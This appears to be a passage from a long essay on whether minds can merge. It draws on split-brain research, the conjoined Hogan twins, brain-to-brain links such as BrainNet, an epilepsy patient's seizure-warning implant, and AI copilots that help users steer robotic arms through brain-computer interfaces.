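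Roelofs argues that when the fusion succeeds, each original person survives as a conscious part of the new one, though most people would say that both had gone. Each brain still takes in information, responds to it and forms a view of the world, much as it did before. There is also no obvious moment at which either person's experience would have stopped. But each loses independence, because the other's thoughts increasingly direct what her mind and body do.

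Roelofs's claim that one conscious subject can be part of another challenges an almost universal orthodoxy in Western philosophy of mind, according to Leidenhag's review of the later book version of *Combining Minds*. Roelofs concedes in *Composite Subjectivity and Functional Structure* that nobody has yet explained what relationship unifies experiences in a single brain. Without such an explanation, it is hard to say whether joining two brains would add a new subject, replace the old ones, or do something else. The argument about gradual change doesn't settle this, since the original people might fade away by degrees, as Dave might when doctors replaced his neurons. Roelofs answers that anyone who says this already treats a subject's existence as a matter of degree, and that the relevant degree may simply be how independent the subject is.

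If Roelofs is right, survival might be bad for the weaker partner. Roelofs suggests that a whole has a mental state to the extent that the state controls what the whole does. A merged pair of equals would have each person's beliefs about half as much as that person does. In the thousand-to-one merger, the woman's beliefs would control almost nothing the merged mind did, so the merged mind would hardly hold them. She could still hold them herself, as a conscious part of a mind that ignored her. That would be worse than ordinary domination, because she couldn't leave or tell anyone.

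But she might not feel trapped. Roelofs thinks people experience events as their own actions when the events fit their intentions and character. A graceful partner could correct a clumsy partner's posture so smoothly that the clumsy one felt he was doing it himself. Between equals who trust each other, this sounds pleasant, and each would influence the other. But a much stronger partner could make its actions fit her character by changing her character, and her sense of agency would then be mistaken.

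She could try to check by reflecting calmly on what she really wanted, which Roelofs calls "soul-searching". This requires her to let in all her thoughts and see which last. In a merged mind, many of those thoughts would come from her partner, and she would have no reliable way to tell which ones.

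## Split brains, joined twins and linked brains

Sotala and Valpola expect two linked brains to become one mind, partly because they think cutting the link between the halves of a single brain leaves two minds. Nobody has joined two adult human brains closely enough to test this. But surgeons have cut the link between the halves in patients with epilepsy, and twins in Canada have grown up with a bridge of tissue between their brains. Researchers have also built much weaker links between the brains of separate people and between those of rats. These cases give some idea of how much connection one mind needs.

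### Cutting a brain in two

The corpus callosum is the thick bundle of nerve fibres that connects the brain's left and right hemispheres. Epileptic seizures can spread through it, so surgeons have sometimes cut it in patients whom drugs didn't help. The operation is now rare.

In the 1960s, Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga worked out how to test one hemisphere at a time. The left hemisphere receives what a person sees to the right of where she is looking, and it controls her right hand. The right hemisphere does the same for the left. In most people, only the left hemisphere can speak. If an experimenter briefly shows a split-brain patient a picture on her left, she typically says she saw nothing, but her left hand can pick out the matching object.

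de Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020), in *Split-Brain*, describe a patient called Joe who saw the word "Texas" on his left. His left hand drew a cowboy hat, and he had no idea why. In another test, experimenters showed a digit on Joe's left and had him guess it aloud while his left hand pointed up or down to correct him, until he reached the right answer. It looks like a game between two people. But perhaps one person knew the digit, had trouble saying it, and used his hand to help himself find the word.

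Combining ideas is even harder for these patients. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who sees "hot" on the left and "dog" on the right. He says he saw "dog" and his left hand draws a fire, but he never reports a hot dog. Each hemisphere has half of an idea, like Sotala and Valpola's economist and physicist before they merge.

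Outside the laboratory, split-brain patients seem like anyone else, and they say they feel unchanged. This is weak evidence, because the report comes from the speaking hemisphere, which may not know what the other one is missing. De Haan and colleagues have a better argument. The right hemisphere can recognize its own face and control a hand, so if it were a separate, silent person, it would probably have made itself known by now. But they admit that nobody has systematically observed these patients in daily life.

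### Divided perception, shared control

Yair Pinto and his colleagues challenged the textbook account in *Split brain* (2017), a study of two patients whose scans confirmed that surgeons had cut the whole corpus callosum. As expected, the patients could not compare pictures on opposite sides of the visual field. But they knew when something had appeared anywhere in the field, and they could report where and what it was far better than chance. They did equally well whether they answered with the left hand, with the right hand or in words. The way they answered also made no difference when they were confident of their answers, which Pinto's group took as a sign that they had consciously seen the object.

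Pinto's group concluded that each patient was a single conscious agent with two streams of vision that didn't combine. De Haan and colleagues compare this to watching a film with the sound out of sync with the picture. A summary from Oxford University Press (2017) concludes more broadly that a unified consciousness doesn't need the connections between the hemispheres' outer layers.

Other experiments had already found that some information gets from one side to the other. Split-brain patients can tell whether two line segments, one on each side, would meet if extended. They can also see two dots flashing one after the other on opposite sides as a single moving dot. In another experiment, patients saw a face made of two different half-faces. They mostly went by the left half when picking out a matching picture, whichever hand they used, and by the right half when naming the face.

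De Haan and colleagues consider three ways in which the hemispheres might coordinate after the operation:

- The surgery spares connections deeper in the brain, which could carry some signals across.
- Each hemisphere has some control over the upper arm on its own side, though not over the fingers.
- One hemisphere may give the other hints. If the right hemisphere sees something at the upper left and the eyes twitch towards it, the left hemisphere can feel the twitch and say where the object was.

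Volz and Gazzaniga (2018) argue that such hints, which they call cross-cueing, could explain Pinto's results without assuming a single conscious controller. Pinto's group replied that Volz and Gazzaniga had no substantive evidence for this. Cross-cueing works best when there are few possible answers, such as a location or one of several familiar objects. It is a less plausible way to convey a picture the patient has never seen.

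Even simple signals take longer to cross after the operation. *Interhemispheric Integration after Callosotomy* combines fifty years of data from tests in which patients press a button when they see a flash. It estimates that after a complete cut, patients take 36 to 61 milliseconds longer to respond with the hand on the opposite side from the flash than with the hand on the same side. The delay is shorter in healthy people. A patient would hardly notice the longer delay in daily life, but it suggests that whatever still connects the hemispheres is a poor substitute for the corpus callosum.

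### A centimetre of fibres

*Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* (Santander, Bekir and colleagues, 2025) reported that a small part of the corpus callosum can keep the two hemispheres fully integrated. *A severed brain reveals an astonishing power to reroute communication* (Petrova, 2025) reports that four of the six adult patients had a complete cut, one had about 62% of the corpus callosum left, and one, known as BT, had about 10%. BT's surgeon had meant to cut all of it but, according to *New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez, 2025), stopped because a nearby artery was becoming congested, and left a strip about a centimetre long at the back.

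The researchers scanned the patients at rest and measured how closely activity in different parts of the brain rose and fell together. In the four patients with complete cuts, activity in the two hemispheres was largely no longer coordinated. In the other two, including BT, coordination between the hemispheres looked nearly the same as in 100 healthy adults.

Bekir and colleagues gave BT and three patients with complete cuts a set of simple bedside tests. In one, an experimenter touched a finger of a blindfolded patient, who had to point out the same spot or raise the same finger, either on that hand or on the other one. In another, patients named an object they were holding. In a third, they looked straight ahead and said how many fingers the experimenter was holding up to one side. Scores are correct answers out of the number of attempts:

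| Task | BT (1 cm left) | NR (complete cut) | TJ (complete cut) | LJ (complete cut) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locating a touch with the same hand | 10/10 | 7/8 | 26/26 | 3/4 |
| Locating a touch with the other hand | 10/10 | 3/8 | 4/30 | 0/3 |
| Naming an object in the right hand | 5/5 | 5/5 | 6/6 | 4/5 |
| Naming an object in the left hand | 4/5 | 3/5 | 0/1 | 1/5 |
| Counting fingers on the right | 4/4 | 4/5 | 3/3 | not tested |
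| Counting fingers on the left | 4/4 | 2/5 | 0/3 | not tested |

TJ tried to name an object in her left hand only once, because she insisted she felt nothing there and the experimenters didn't want to frustrate her. Yet she had located every touch on that hand when she could answer with it.

She also struggled to copy patterns with coloured blocks using her right hand, and said something was wrong with her vision. Her left hand then quickly copied most of them. Her explanation was wrong, and apparently came from a hemisphere that didn't know why the task was hard. Someone who merged with a stronger mind might be just as wrong when explaining a decision the other mind had made.

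Bekir and colleagues conclude that the patients with complete cuts showed no sign of the unified control Pinto reported. Their best evidence comes from TJ, who had to locate a touch with the other hand and was right four times out of thirty, fewer than the seven or eight expected from guessing. Other results are much less clear. NR named three of five objects in his left hand and could make gestures and copy block patterns with either hand. The patients answered the visual test only in speech, so it can't show whether they would have done better answering with the left hand. Gazzaniga, a co-author of both 2025 papers, has defended the classical account for decades, so it would help if a group without a stake in the dispute repeated the tests.

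BT's results are harder to explain. The strip he kept mainly connects areas involved in vision, so the researchers expected him to fail the tests of touch and language, but he passed them all. They suspect that his brain rerouted its signals through the strip during the six years before they tested him. Michael Miller, one of the researchers, told Fernandez that they had found "unusual routing" from the front of the brain to the back.

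Earlier patients with a similar strip did fail some tests, but doctors had examined them within six months of surgery, when their brains had had less time to adapt. Other research gives less support to the idea of recovery. *On the role of the corpus callosum in interhemispheric functional connectivity in humans* compared scans of 22 patients before and after surgery and found a marked loss of coordination between the hemispheres, with no sign of recovery in the few patients followed for years. Nobody tested BT soon after his operation, so he may never have had the symptoms. Miller's team has begun following new patients over time, which should help to settle whether patients recover.

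The strip itself probably matters, because all four patients in the bedside tests kept their deeper connections but only BT performed normally. Computer models presented to the Cognitive Neuroscience Society (2025) also suggest that the deeper connections can't keep large networks working together across the hemispheres. Those connections might still carry a little information, which could be enough to explain some of Pinto's results.

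If the fibres were spread evenly, the tenth of the corpus callosum that BT kept would contain about 25 million. This fits Sotala and Valpola's guess that fusing two brains would take at least millions of connections. But BT's hemispheres had worked together for 22 years before the operation, so his brain only had to preserve existing coordination, while two strangers' brains would have to develop it. People born without a corpus callosum often have none of the problems that surgery causes, so development matters too. An engineer therefore couldn't work out from BT's fibre count how many connections two strangers would need.

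### One subject or two

None of these tests directly shows how many subjects of experience a split-brain patient contains. De Haan and colleagues disagree among themselves about this, but they jointly concluded that the evidence was insufficient. The 2025 results add evidence about what the hemispheres can share, but they are all consistent with the view that TJ is one person with badly divided information.

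Theories of consciousness also give different answers. Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory uses a quantity called Φ (phi), which measures how much information a system integrates as a whole, beyond what its parts do separately. According to the theory, a conscious subject exists where Φ reaches a local peak. An intact brain has one peak because its hemispheres are closely connected. *An information integration theory of consciousness* argues that cutting the corpus callosum leaves two peaks, one in each hemisphere. The hemispheres still form a larger system through the deeper parts of the brain, but its Φ is much lower.

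Tononi's theory implies that two people could become one at a particular moment, even if engineers linked their brains by adding one tiny connection at a time. Suppose each brain has a Φ of 10 (the numbers are invented). While the linked pair has a Φ of 2, there are two subjects. Once the pair reaches 11, the whole has a higher Φ than either brain, and there is only one subject. Roelofs thinks both people could survive as conscious parts of the new mind, whereas on Tononi's theory the new mind would contain no separate subjects.

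Under recurrent processing theory, a single mind can contain information it hasn't integrated. When a healthy person tracks several moving objects, each hemisphere independently follows only the ones on the opposite side of her visual field, yet she seems to see them all at once. A split-brain patient may be an extreme case of this. If so, integration can't be what makes an experience hers, and connecting two brains might not turn two subjects into one.

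De Haan and colleagues also take seriously the stranger possibilities that a patient might have two subjects who share some experiences, or even something like one and a half points of view. They suggest asking a patient to choose freely among four options and signal her choice by imagining something specific, while a scanner reads each hemisphere separately. Two unbiased, independent choosers would agree only about a quarter of the time. But the hemispheres share a lifetime of habits, so they might often agree even if there were two subjects. Frequent disagreement would be much more informative than frequent agreement, since it is hard to see how a single subject could repeatedly make two different choices at once.

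### Krista and Tatiana Hogan

Krista and Tatiana Hogan were born in British Columbia in 2006, joined at the head. A bridge of tissue has connected their thalami since birth. The thalami are structures deep in the brain that pass sensory signals to the cortex.

Most of what the public knows about the twins comes from their family, their doctors and journalists. Susan Dominus, who spent time with them for a 2011 article in the *New York Times Magazine*, reported that Krista likes ketchup and Tatiana doesn't. The family noticed this when Tatiana tried to scrape ketchup off her own tongue while only Krista was eating it. Relatives also say that one twin can name what the other is looking at. A Canadian television documentary reported that each can control some of the other's limbs.

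Dominus also described a test by the twins' neurosurgeon, Douglas Cochrane, and his team. They covered one twin's eyes and flashed a light into the other's, and scalp electrodes picked up a response from the visual area of the twin whose eyes were covered. The team didn't publish the result, and some neuroscientists think such recordings are too imprecise to rely on.

There are almost no published experiments on what the twins share, though a useful one would be simple. An experimenter could show one twin a series of pictures while the other, with her eyes covered, guessed which of four possibilities each one was. Hints would be hard to rule out, because the twins lie side by side and each can feel the other move or hear her breathe. They could use cross-cueing, as split-brain patients may do. The stories about the twins may well be true, but we can't tell from them how much passes through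 the bridge.

Tom Cochrane argues in *A Case of Shared Consciousness* that, if the stories are accurate, the twins probably share experiences while remaining two subjects, though he accepts that no practical test can show this directly. On his view, there would be one taste of ketchup, and both girls would have it. A more cautious reading, which predicts the same behaviour, is that the signal reaches both brains and each produces its own taste, just as two televisions can show the same broadcast.

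Peter Langland-Hassan uses the case to question the common belief that people cannot be wrong about whose experience they are noticing. If Tatiana can inspect a sensation that belongs to Krista, she could mistake it for her own. Introspection in a merged mind would be open to the same error.

The ketchup story also suggests that two people can share a sensation but react to it differently, since Krista enjoys the taste and Tatiana wants it off her tongue. The twins, their family and their doctors regard them as two people with different personalities. If they do share sensations, they are higher on the scale of phenomenal unity than two ordinary people, but they haven't become one agent. They grew up this way, though, so we can't infer from their case what would happen to two independent adults who joined their brains later.

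### Linking separate brains

Engineers have linked separate human brains in the laboratory, though only very weakly. In BrainNet, which Linxing Jiang, Rajesh Rao and colleagues presented in 2019, three people played a game like Tetris together. As *Merging Minds* (Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues, 2023) describes it, two "senders" watched the game and decided whether to rotate a falling block. Electrodes on their scalps detected each decision, and a computer sent it over the internet to a "receiver" who couldn't see the game. She learned their decisions through magnetic pulses to her visual cortex. She then made her own choice, which electrodes also detected, and the senders could correct her in a second round.

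Five groups of three people played and averaged about 81% correct, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. When the experimenters corrupted one sender's messages, receivers learned to trust the other sender more.

Each message was a single yes or no, so it carried at most one bit. With two senders and two rounds, the receiver got at most four bits a game. If a game took half a minute, that was at most about one bit every eight seconds, far less than the senders could have told her by speaking.

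The receiver didn't share a sender's thought about the block, either. She either saw a flash of light or didn't, and she knew what each meant because the experimenters had explained the code. Lyreskog and colleagues suggest that today's technology connects minds without creating a collective one. BrainNet is a good example, because its messages reached the receiver's brain directly but she could still weigh and ignore them.

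In 2015, Miguel Pais-Vieira and colleagues implanted electrodes in the touch areas of rats' brains and connected as many as four rats through a computer, which recorded activity in one brain and delivered electrical pulses to another. The linked rats could classify signals, and could store information about a touch by passing it from one brain to the next. In one task, the experimenters encoded changes in temperature and air pressure as pulses and combined the rats' responses into a forecast of rain. The groups did as well as single rats or better.

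The rats didn't know they were forecasting the weather. The experimenters chose what the pulses stood for, and the computer controlled which brain received them. When a rat had to distinguish two patterns, its response could convey at most one bit. The experiment shows that several brains can contribute to one calculation, as several people can by each answering one question on a form. It gives little reason to think that the rats shared a mind.

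The computer in these experiments only relays messages. Lyreskog and colleagues expect future links in which it also organizes what people send and perhaps adds content of its own. They worry that such links could give someone a new desire without anyone being able to tell where it came from. They knew of no working example in 2023, but this design would be the closest to merging with an AI.

### Comparing the connections

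Sandberg, in *We, Borg*, estimated how much information a collective mind would have to pass between its members. He took speech and body language as the lower limit and a complete connection, with signals as dense as those inside a brain, as the upper limit. He thought that the corpus callosum was a likely guide to what it takes to make two units part of one mind. The table sets his estimates beside BrainNet's rate:

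| Connection | Approximate information per second |
|---|---|
| BrainNet, if a game takes half a minute | 0.1 bits |
| Speech and body language | 10 to 100 bits |
| An intact corpus callosum | 10 billion bits |
| Complete interconnection of brains | 1 billion billion bits |

Sandberg's figure for the corpus callosum is a theoretical maximum. To reach it, each of the 200 to 250 million fibres would have to carry 40 to 50 bits per second without repeating what any other fibre carried. Real nerve fibres often carry overlapping signals, so the true figure is probably much lower. Sandberg's figure also counts everything the fibres could carry, whereas BrainNet's counts messages that affected the game.

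Still, the differences are so large that some conclusions are safe. Laboratory links between people are slower than conversation, so they are no evidence that brains have begun to merge. BT's results suggest that a tenth of the corpus callosum may be enough to keep two hemispheres working as one. On Sandberg's estimate, that tenth would carry about a billion bits a second, or ten million times the upper figure for speech. We know almost nothing about what happens between those two rates. The Hogan twins may fall in that range, but nobody has measured how much information the bridge between their brains carries.

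It is also doubtful that the amount of information exchanged determines whether there is one mind. According to the University of Amsterdam's *Split brain does not lead to split consciousness* (2017), the operation all but eliminates communication between the hemispheres. If Pinto is right, they can still belong to a single subject, while two people who talk at length remain two. The hemispheres also share other things, including a body, the deeper parts of the brain and a past, none of which two people with a fast link between their brains would share at first. If Pinto is wrong and the operation creates two subjects, Sotala and Valpola's prediction is much more plausible, though someone would still have to show that linking brains can turn two subjects into one.

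None of these cases joins a person to a far more capable partner. BT's hemispheres developed together, the Hogan twins are the same age, and the players in BrainNet were all human. The closest to an unequal partnership is between the hemisphere that can speak and the one that can't. When TJ was asked about the object in her left hand, the speaking hemisphere answered for both and sincerely reported that there was nothing to feel. Researchers know otherwise only because they can question the other hemisphere through the left hand. If a woman merged with an AI that controlled what the two of them said, her friends would need a way to reach her that didn't go through the AI.

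## People who live with brain implants

An Australian woman named Rita Leggett had epilepsy from early childhood. In 2010, when she was 49, a surgeon in Melbourne gave her an implant that warned her of coming seizures, and she came to feel that she and the device were one. *How I became myself after merging with a computer* (Gilbert, Ienca and Cook, 2023) describes her case from interviews over six years. Frederic Gilbert, a philosopher, had talked to many people with implants but had never met anyone who spoke so revealingly about merging with one.

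### A warning light

Christine Kenneally's *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?* (2021) explains how the implant worked. The surgeon laid a strip of sixteen electrodes across the surface of Leggett's brain and ran wires under her skin to a unit in her chest, which sent the recordings to a device she carried. Once the system had recorded about half a dozen of her seizures, researchers tuned its software to her brain's activity. From then on, a red light gave her about fifteen minutes' warning, enough time for a drug to work.

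Leggett had averaged three seizures a month. During the two-year trial she had none, according to the Star-Telegram's *Tiny computer in woman's brain changed her life* (2023). She could drive and see people, and she felt she made better decisions. She also tried online dating and married a man she met that way. "We were calibrated together," she told Kenneally about the implant. "We became one."

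Leggett's implant read signals from her brain but never stimulated it. She saw its warnings as a light, which was either red or not and so carried at most one bit. She also decided for herself whether to take the drug. Her feeling of oneness therefore can't have come from sharing thoughts with a machine. It probably came from reliability, because, as Kenneally puts it, Leggett had never before had a self she could trust.

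### Losing the implant

NeuroVista, which made the device, ran out of money in 2013. Leggett tried to buy the device, and her husband was willing to take out a second mortgage to pay for it, but surgeons removed it and her seizures came back. When Kenneally visited more than six years later, Leggett wept at the first question about it.

Gilbert, Ienca and Cook suggest that the implant created a "de novo (symbiotic) person", whom the company failed to preserve. If this were literally true, the woman who agreed to the operation would have ceased to exist soon after it, and her four children would have lost their mother. But Leggett remembered her earlier life and still had her old relationships. She had become a different sort of person but was numerically the same one.

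Leggett's later life also makes it hard to believe that removing the device ended anyone's existence. She stayed married. Because the implant had freed her from the fog that used to follow each seizure, she had learned to notice the odd feelings that came before a seizure. She now takes a pill when she notices them, sometimes after asking her husband, and by 2020 she was free of seizures again. She told Kenneally that losing the device was terrible, that what she had gained from it was valuable, and that she would love another.

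The harm was still serious. Marcello Ienca compares removing such a device without consent to removing an organ, and thinks only medical necessity could justify it. But a right to refuse removal would not have given Leggett what she wanted, because she needed someone to maintain the device. The battery lasted three years, and no company remained to help if a wire broke or the wound became infected. A bankrupt company can't honour a duty to support its implants, so regulators would have to make companies set aside money before they implant anything, and give their designs to another firm if they fail.

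Leggett lost an implant that gave her warnings, and she eventually learned to do part of its job herself. Someone who had relied on an implant for memory or judgement might be unable to do the same, or even to argue for its return. *A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech* (2025) asks whether manufacturers should keep their property rights in a device that has become part of someone's body. It proposes that companies stop implanting devices for non-medical purposes until researchers understand the effects on the mind. Healthy people would lose little by this for now, because no company sells them an implant worth having.

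### Six patients with the same device

Fifteen people received the implant in NeuroVista's trial. For *Embodiment and Estrangement*, Gilbert, Cook and colleagues (2017) interviewed six of them, five in person for about an hour each and one by email. They asked open-ended questions and grouped the answers by theme.

Four of the six patients said the device gave them more confidence or control. One of them, who had taken up activities such as cricket, said it hadn't changed him as a person. A fifth patient ignored the warnings and kept doing what he had always done. The sixth, Patient 3, became depressed. She said the device was always beeping and always red, and that it made her feel she had no control over what she was going to do.

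Her story closely matches that of Hannah Galvin, whom Kenneally interviewed. Galvin was a dancer who had her first major seizure at 16 and preferred not to think about her epilepsy. She joined the trial at 22 and hated the implant almost immediately. It felt as though someone else was inside her head. The warning light flashed constantly because she was having as many as a hundred tiny seizures a day, which neither she nor her doctors had known about.

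The device gave both women accurate information about themselves. Leggett got a few warnings a month and could act on them. Galvin got a hundred a day and could do nothing useful with them, and they destroyed her picture of herself as a healthy person who occasionally had a seizure. A more intelligent partner would presumably discover many more unwelcome facts about its user. The user could ask it not to share them, but then it would be deciding what she knew about her own mind.

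Not everyone reacts as Galvin did. In *Living with Brain Data*, Zhu and Marathe (2025) found that people with epilepsy implants strongly wanted to see the data from their devices to understand and manage their condition. They were generally satisfied unless their seizures or medication increased. Zhu and Marathe also point out that a patient can't easily set an implant aside, as she could a watch that measures her pulse.

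### Whether implants change personality

Gilbert and his colleagues conclude that intelligent implants can profoundly change a patient's sense of self, but their evidence is weaker than it first appears. Patient 6 in the interviews is almost certainly Leggett, since both say they "found" themselves with the device, and Kenneally reports that Leggett was the sixth patient Gilbert reached. The interviews and the later case report therefore contain only one account of fusion with a device between them. Gilbert first spoke to Leggett in 2015, two years after she lost the implant, so her grief may have affected her memory of living with it.

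Other reports come from people with deep brain stimulation, in which electrodes send pulses into the brain to treat conditions such as Parkinson's disease. Kenneally describes a 2006 French study in which, two years after otherwise successful operations, 65% of patients had been through a breakdown in their marriage or relationship and 64% wanted to leave their careers. Their intellect was unchanged, and they were no more anxious or depressed than before. One man said he felt like RoboCop, under remote control.

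Even these results needn't mean that stimulation changed anyone's personality. Gilbert suspects that some patients had built their relationships around the illness, so the relationships stopped working when the illness went away. A wife who has cared for her husband for ten years may not know what to do when he wants to go out every night. Changes in self-image also follow ordinary epilepsy surgery, which involves no implanted computer. In research that Gilbert and colleagues cite, these changes were greatest in people whose seizures had begun by adolescence, as Leggett's and Galvin's had.

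Other researchers have looked for personality changes and found none. CURE Epilepsy's *Epilepsy Brain Implant Does Not Transform Patients' Sense of Self or Personality* (2021) summarizes a study of patients whose implants detect abnormal activity and respond to it automatically. The researchers found no change in personality or self-perception caused by the device, though patients gained new insights into their illness. Medical Xpress' *Epilepsy brain implant does not transform patients' sense of self* (2021) reports their warning that future devices might be designed to alter personality or behaviour to treat psychiatric disorders. The Day quotes Judy Illes, a co-author of the 2017 interviews, who also doubts that such treatments change "who a person is".

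The sceptics have the better case about personality. Gilbert and colleagues admit that their sample was small, that the results don't generalize, and that they couldn't isolate the cause of the changes. Nobody had measured the six patients' self-image before surgery in a way that allowed comparison. But harm could also be missing from the evidence. Gilbert has noticed that he sometimes stops hearing from patients who did badly, and companies don't have to publish the results of failed trials.

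A better study would test patients before and after surgery, ask their families the same questions, and compare the patients with people whose seizures stopped with drugs alone. If both groups changed equally, the implant would probably not be the cause. Gilbert would still have a point about the limits of questionnaires, because a one-to-five rating of Leggett's confidence would have missed most of what she had to say.

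### Getting back what they had lost

Leggett's implant advised her, but many newer ones carry out what the user intends. Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed, tapped a screen with a stick in his mouth before he received his Neuralink implant. He told Vance, "I just draw in resources and give nothing out." He wanted to play video games again, and he hoped that being experimented on would give him a purpose, since the results might help other people. He worried most about how much it would hurt his mother if something went wrong in the operation.

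Casey, who has ALS, uses an implant that translates activity in the speech area of his brain into words. In *Living life through a brain-computer interface*, he explains that losing his voice would have meant losing his livelihood and being cut off from society. Both men wanted to recover abilities that most people have.

Even the most impressive demonstrations restore ordinary abilities. In *Control of a commercially available vehicle by a tetraplegic human*, Zou, Gamez and colleagues (2025) report that a participant in California used an implant to drive a real car around a test course in Michigan. In a simulated town with traffic, the participant drove as well as people without paralysis, but no better.

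Users can nevertheless come to experience a device as part of their bodies. *Consent in flux* (2026) discusses interviews that Kögel and colleagues conducted with nine users of brain-computer interfaces. On about the second day of training, one of them, Nicole, switched from saying she moved the robotic arm to saying she moved her arm. Another user got cross with himself when the computer produced a wrong command because he assumed he hadn't concentrated properly, though the software may have been at fault.

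### How a person and an AI share an arm

It is harder to tell whose mistake it was when an AI helps with the movement. Johannes Lee and colleagues tested such a system in *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025). Their participants wore a cap that picked up electrical activity through the scalp, so none of them needed surgery. They used a robotic arm to move blocks onto crosses marked on a table. It worked roughly as follows:

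1. The user attempts or imagines a movement, and the cap records the brain activity that goes with it.
2. A decoder turns this activity into a direction and speed. It combines each noisy reading with a prediction based on earlier ones, which keeps the arm from jerking about.
3. An AI "copilot" with a camera locates the blocks and crosses and works out where the user is probably heading.
4. When the arm comes within 2.54 centimetres of a suitable block, it picks the block up by itself. Near a cross, it puts the block down.
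5. The user sees what has happened and steers the arm to the next place, or tries to correct a mistake.

Four people took part, three without impairments and a man paralysed from the waist down. All four were faster with the copilot, according to UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025). The paralysed man moved four blocks in about six and a half minutes with the copilot, which he couldn't do without it. In a separate cursor test, he hit targets 3.9 times as fast with the copilot, against 2.1 times for the others, according to the review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026).

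In another test, participants had to move a single block to a cross. The table shows how many attempts succeeded:

| Participant | Without the copilot | With the copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Paralysed man | 0 of 32 | 10 of 32 |
| First unimpaired participant | 10 of 32 | 25 of 32 |
| Second unimpaired participant | 3 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Third unimpaired participant | 12 of 32 | 30 of 32 |

The review gives the paralysed man a success rate of 93% when he moved four blocks in sequence, much better than his ten out of 32 here, probably because he could go back and correct mistakes in the longer task. The results also leave out two other paralysed volunteers, whom Lee's group tried for a day but didn't continue with because the decoder couldn't read their attempted leg movements well enough.

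### Whose action it is

The paralysed man never succeeded with a single block on his own, but with the copilot he succeeded 31% of the time. There were four blocks and four crosses on the table, so an arm that chose at random would pick the right block and the right cross one time in sixteen, or about 6%. He was presumably choosing the block and telling the arm where to go, while the copilot did the grasping.

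Ordinary actions involve a similar division of labor. When a woman picks up a cup, she decides to drink, and parts of her nervous system that she knows nothing about adjust her fingers. We still say she picked up the cup. By the same standard, the man moved the blocks, as long as the arm would have gone elsewhere if he had wanted it to.

The copilot sometimes failed to meet this standard. In some of the man's early trials, the arm's target depended on both its distance from each block and the direction he was steering. It once picked up the wrong block, and it twice failed to put a block down on a cross it had reached. An older system, described in *Autonomy Infused Teleoperation with Application to BCI Manipulation* (2015), helped two people with brain implants use a robotic hand. The hand kept squeezing an object until the user's signal to let go exceeded a fixed threshold, so someone who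 wanted to let go but produced too weak a signal would have kept holding on.

A better copilot could make this worse by learning the user's habits. Suppose it has learned that a woman reaches for the red block rather than the blue one 95% of the time, which makes the odds 19 to 1 in favour of red. Today she wants the blue one, and her brain activity is five times as likely to occur when she is aiming for blue as when she is aiming for red. Combining the two, the copilot should still favour red by 19 to 5, and it would be right in most such cases. Over a month it would save her a lot of time, but it would make it hardest for her to get what she wants on the days she departs from her habits.

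Users seem to care about how much control they have. *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* notes that highly automated systems can outperform direct control by the user, yet users preferred more control. A designer who measured only speed and accuracy would give users less control than they want.

### Feeling in control when the machine helps

*Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions* (Evans, Gale and colleagues, 2015) gives reason to doubt that a user would notice if her assistant took over. The researchers trained fifteen healthy people to move a cursor left or right by imagining clasping one hand. They then secretly altered how the cursor moved. Sometimes it responded up to 3.75 seconds late, and in some trials it moved at random. In one of the two experiments, it sometimes went the opposite way. After each trial,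 the participants said whether they had felt in control of the cursor.

Delays and reversals usually made people feel less in control of the cursor. But when people were controlling it badly and the alteration happened to send it the right way, they often felt in control, and the feeling could grow stronger as the cursor departed further from their brain signals. They seemed to judge mainly by whether they saw the result they wanted. A good copilot produces that result, so its users could feel most in control when it is making its largest corrections.

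Other experiments had similar results. *Mine Works Better* reviews studies in which researchers faked some or all of the successes, and people felt they were acting even when they had no control. In *Embodied neurofeedback with an anthropomorphic robotic hand* (2016), 21 people rated their agency over a robotic hand. The average was 1.59 when the hand followed their brain activity, 0.78 when its movements were a sham, and −0.35 when it did the opposite of what they intended. The difference between the first two averages was not statistically significant.

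Inflated feedback can also affect real skill. Alimardani, Nishio and Ishiguro (2016), in *The Importance of Visual Feedback Design in BCIs*, report that people controlling a humanlike robot improved when the researchers made their performance look better than it was. But *Mine Works Better* describes another study in which inflated feedback helped weak performers and made strong ones worse. An assistant that hides its user's mistakes may therefore help her at first but later stop her from improving.

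Most of these people were healthy and wore caps instead of having implants. In *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity* (2025), Bertoni, Noel and colleagues analysed data from a man with paralysis who had electrodes in his motor cortex. When he tried to move his hand, a computer decoded the attempt and a sleeve on his arm stimulated the muscles. He saw a virtual hand in place of his own. The researchers could make the real hand, the virtual hand or both do the opposite of what he had tried to do, and they then asked him whether he had generated the movement.

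He consistently said yes when both hands obeyed him and no when neither did. When only one obeyed, which hand it was made almost no difference to his answers. The timing of a slow rhythm in his motor cortex, about a quarter of a second before the movement, predicted them better. So his feeling of having acted depended partly on the state of his brain before there was any result to judge. These results come from one man, though the researchers also found a link between such rhythms and the sense of agency in healthy people.

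Checking the software would be safer than asking the user how she feels. Engineers could record what the decoder read and what the arm did, and count how often the copilot overrode her. They could also occasionally ask her to choose an unusual target and see whether the arm went there.

These checks work because the user knows what she wants and can recognize it. Anyone in Lee's laboratory could tell that the arm had picked up the wrong block. The copilot had no plans of its own, and the task it was helping with was one a child can do by hand.

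Leggett's implant was different because it could predict her seizures, a narrow task but one she couldn't do herself. If the light turned red, she took her pill and nothing happened, she couldn't tell whether the pill had prevented a seizure or none had been coming. She had to rely on the researchers, who compared the device's predictions with recorded seizures and found that it worked remarkably well for only three of the ten patients who completed the trial.

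## Teams of a human and a stronger machine

Rita Leggett couldn't check her implant's warnings, because she had no way of predicting seizures herself. Chess players, by contrast, understand the game their programs play, and they have worked with stronger programs for more than twenty years. Their results are the clearest evidence of what a person still contributes when working with a far better machine.

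### When people helped the machine

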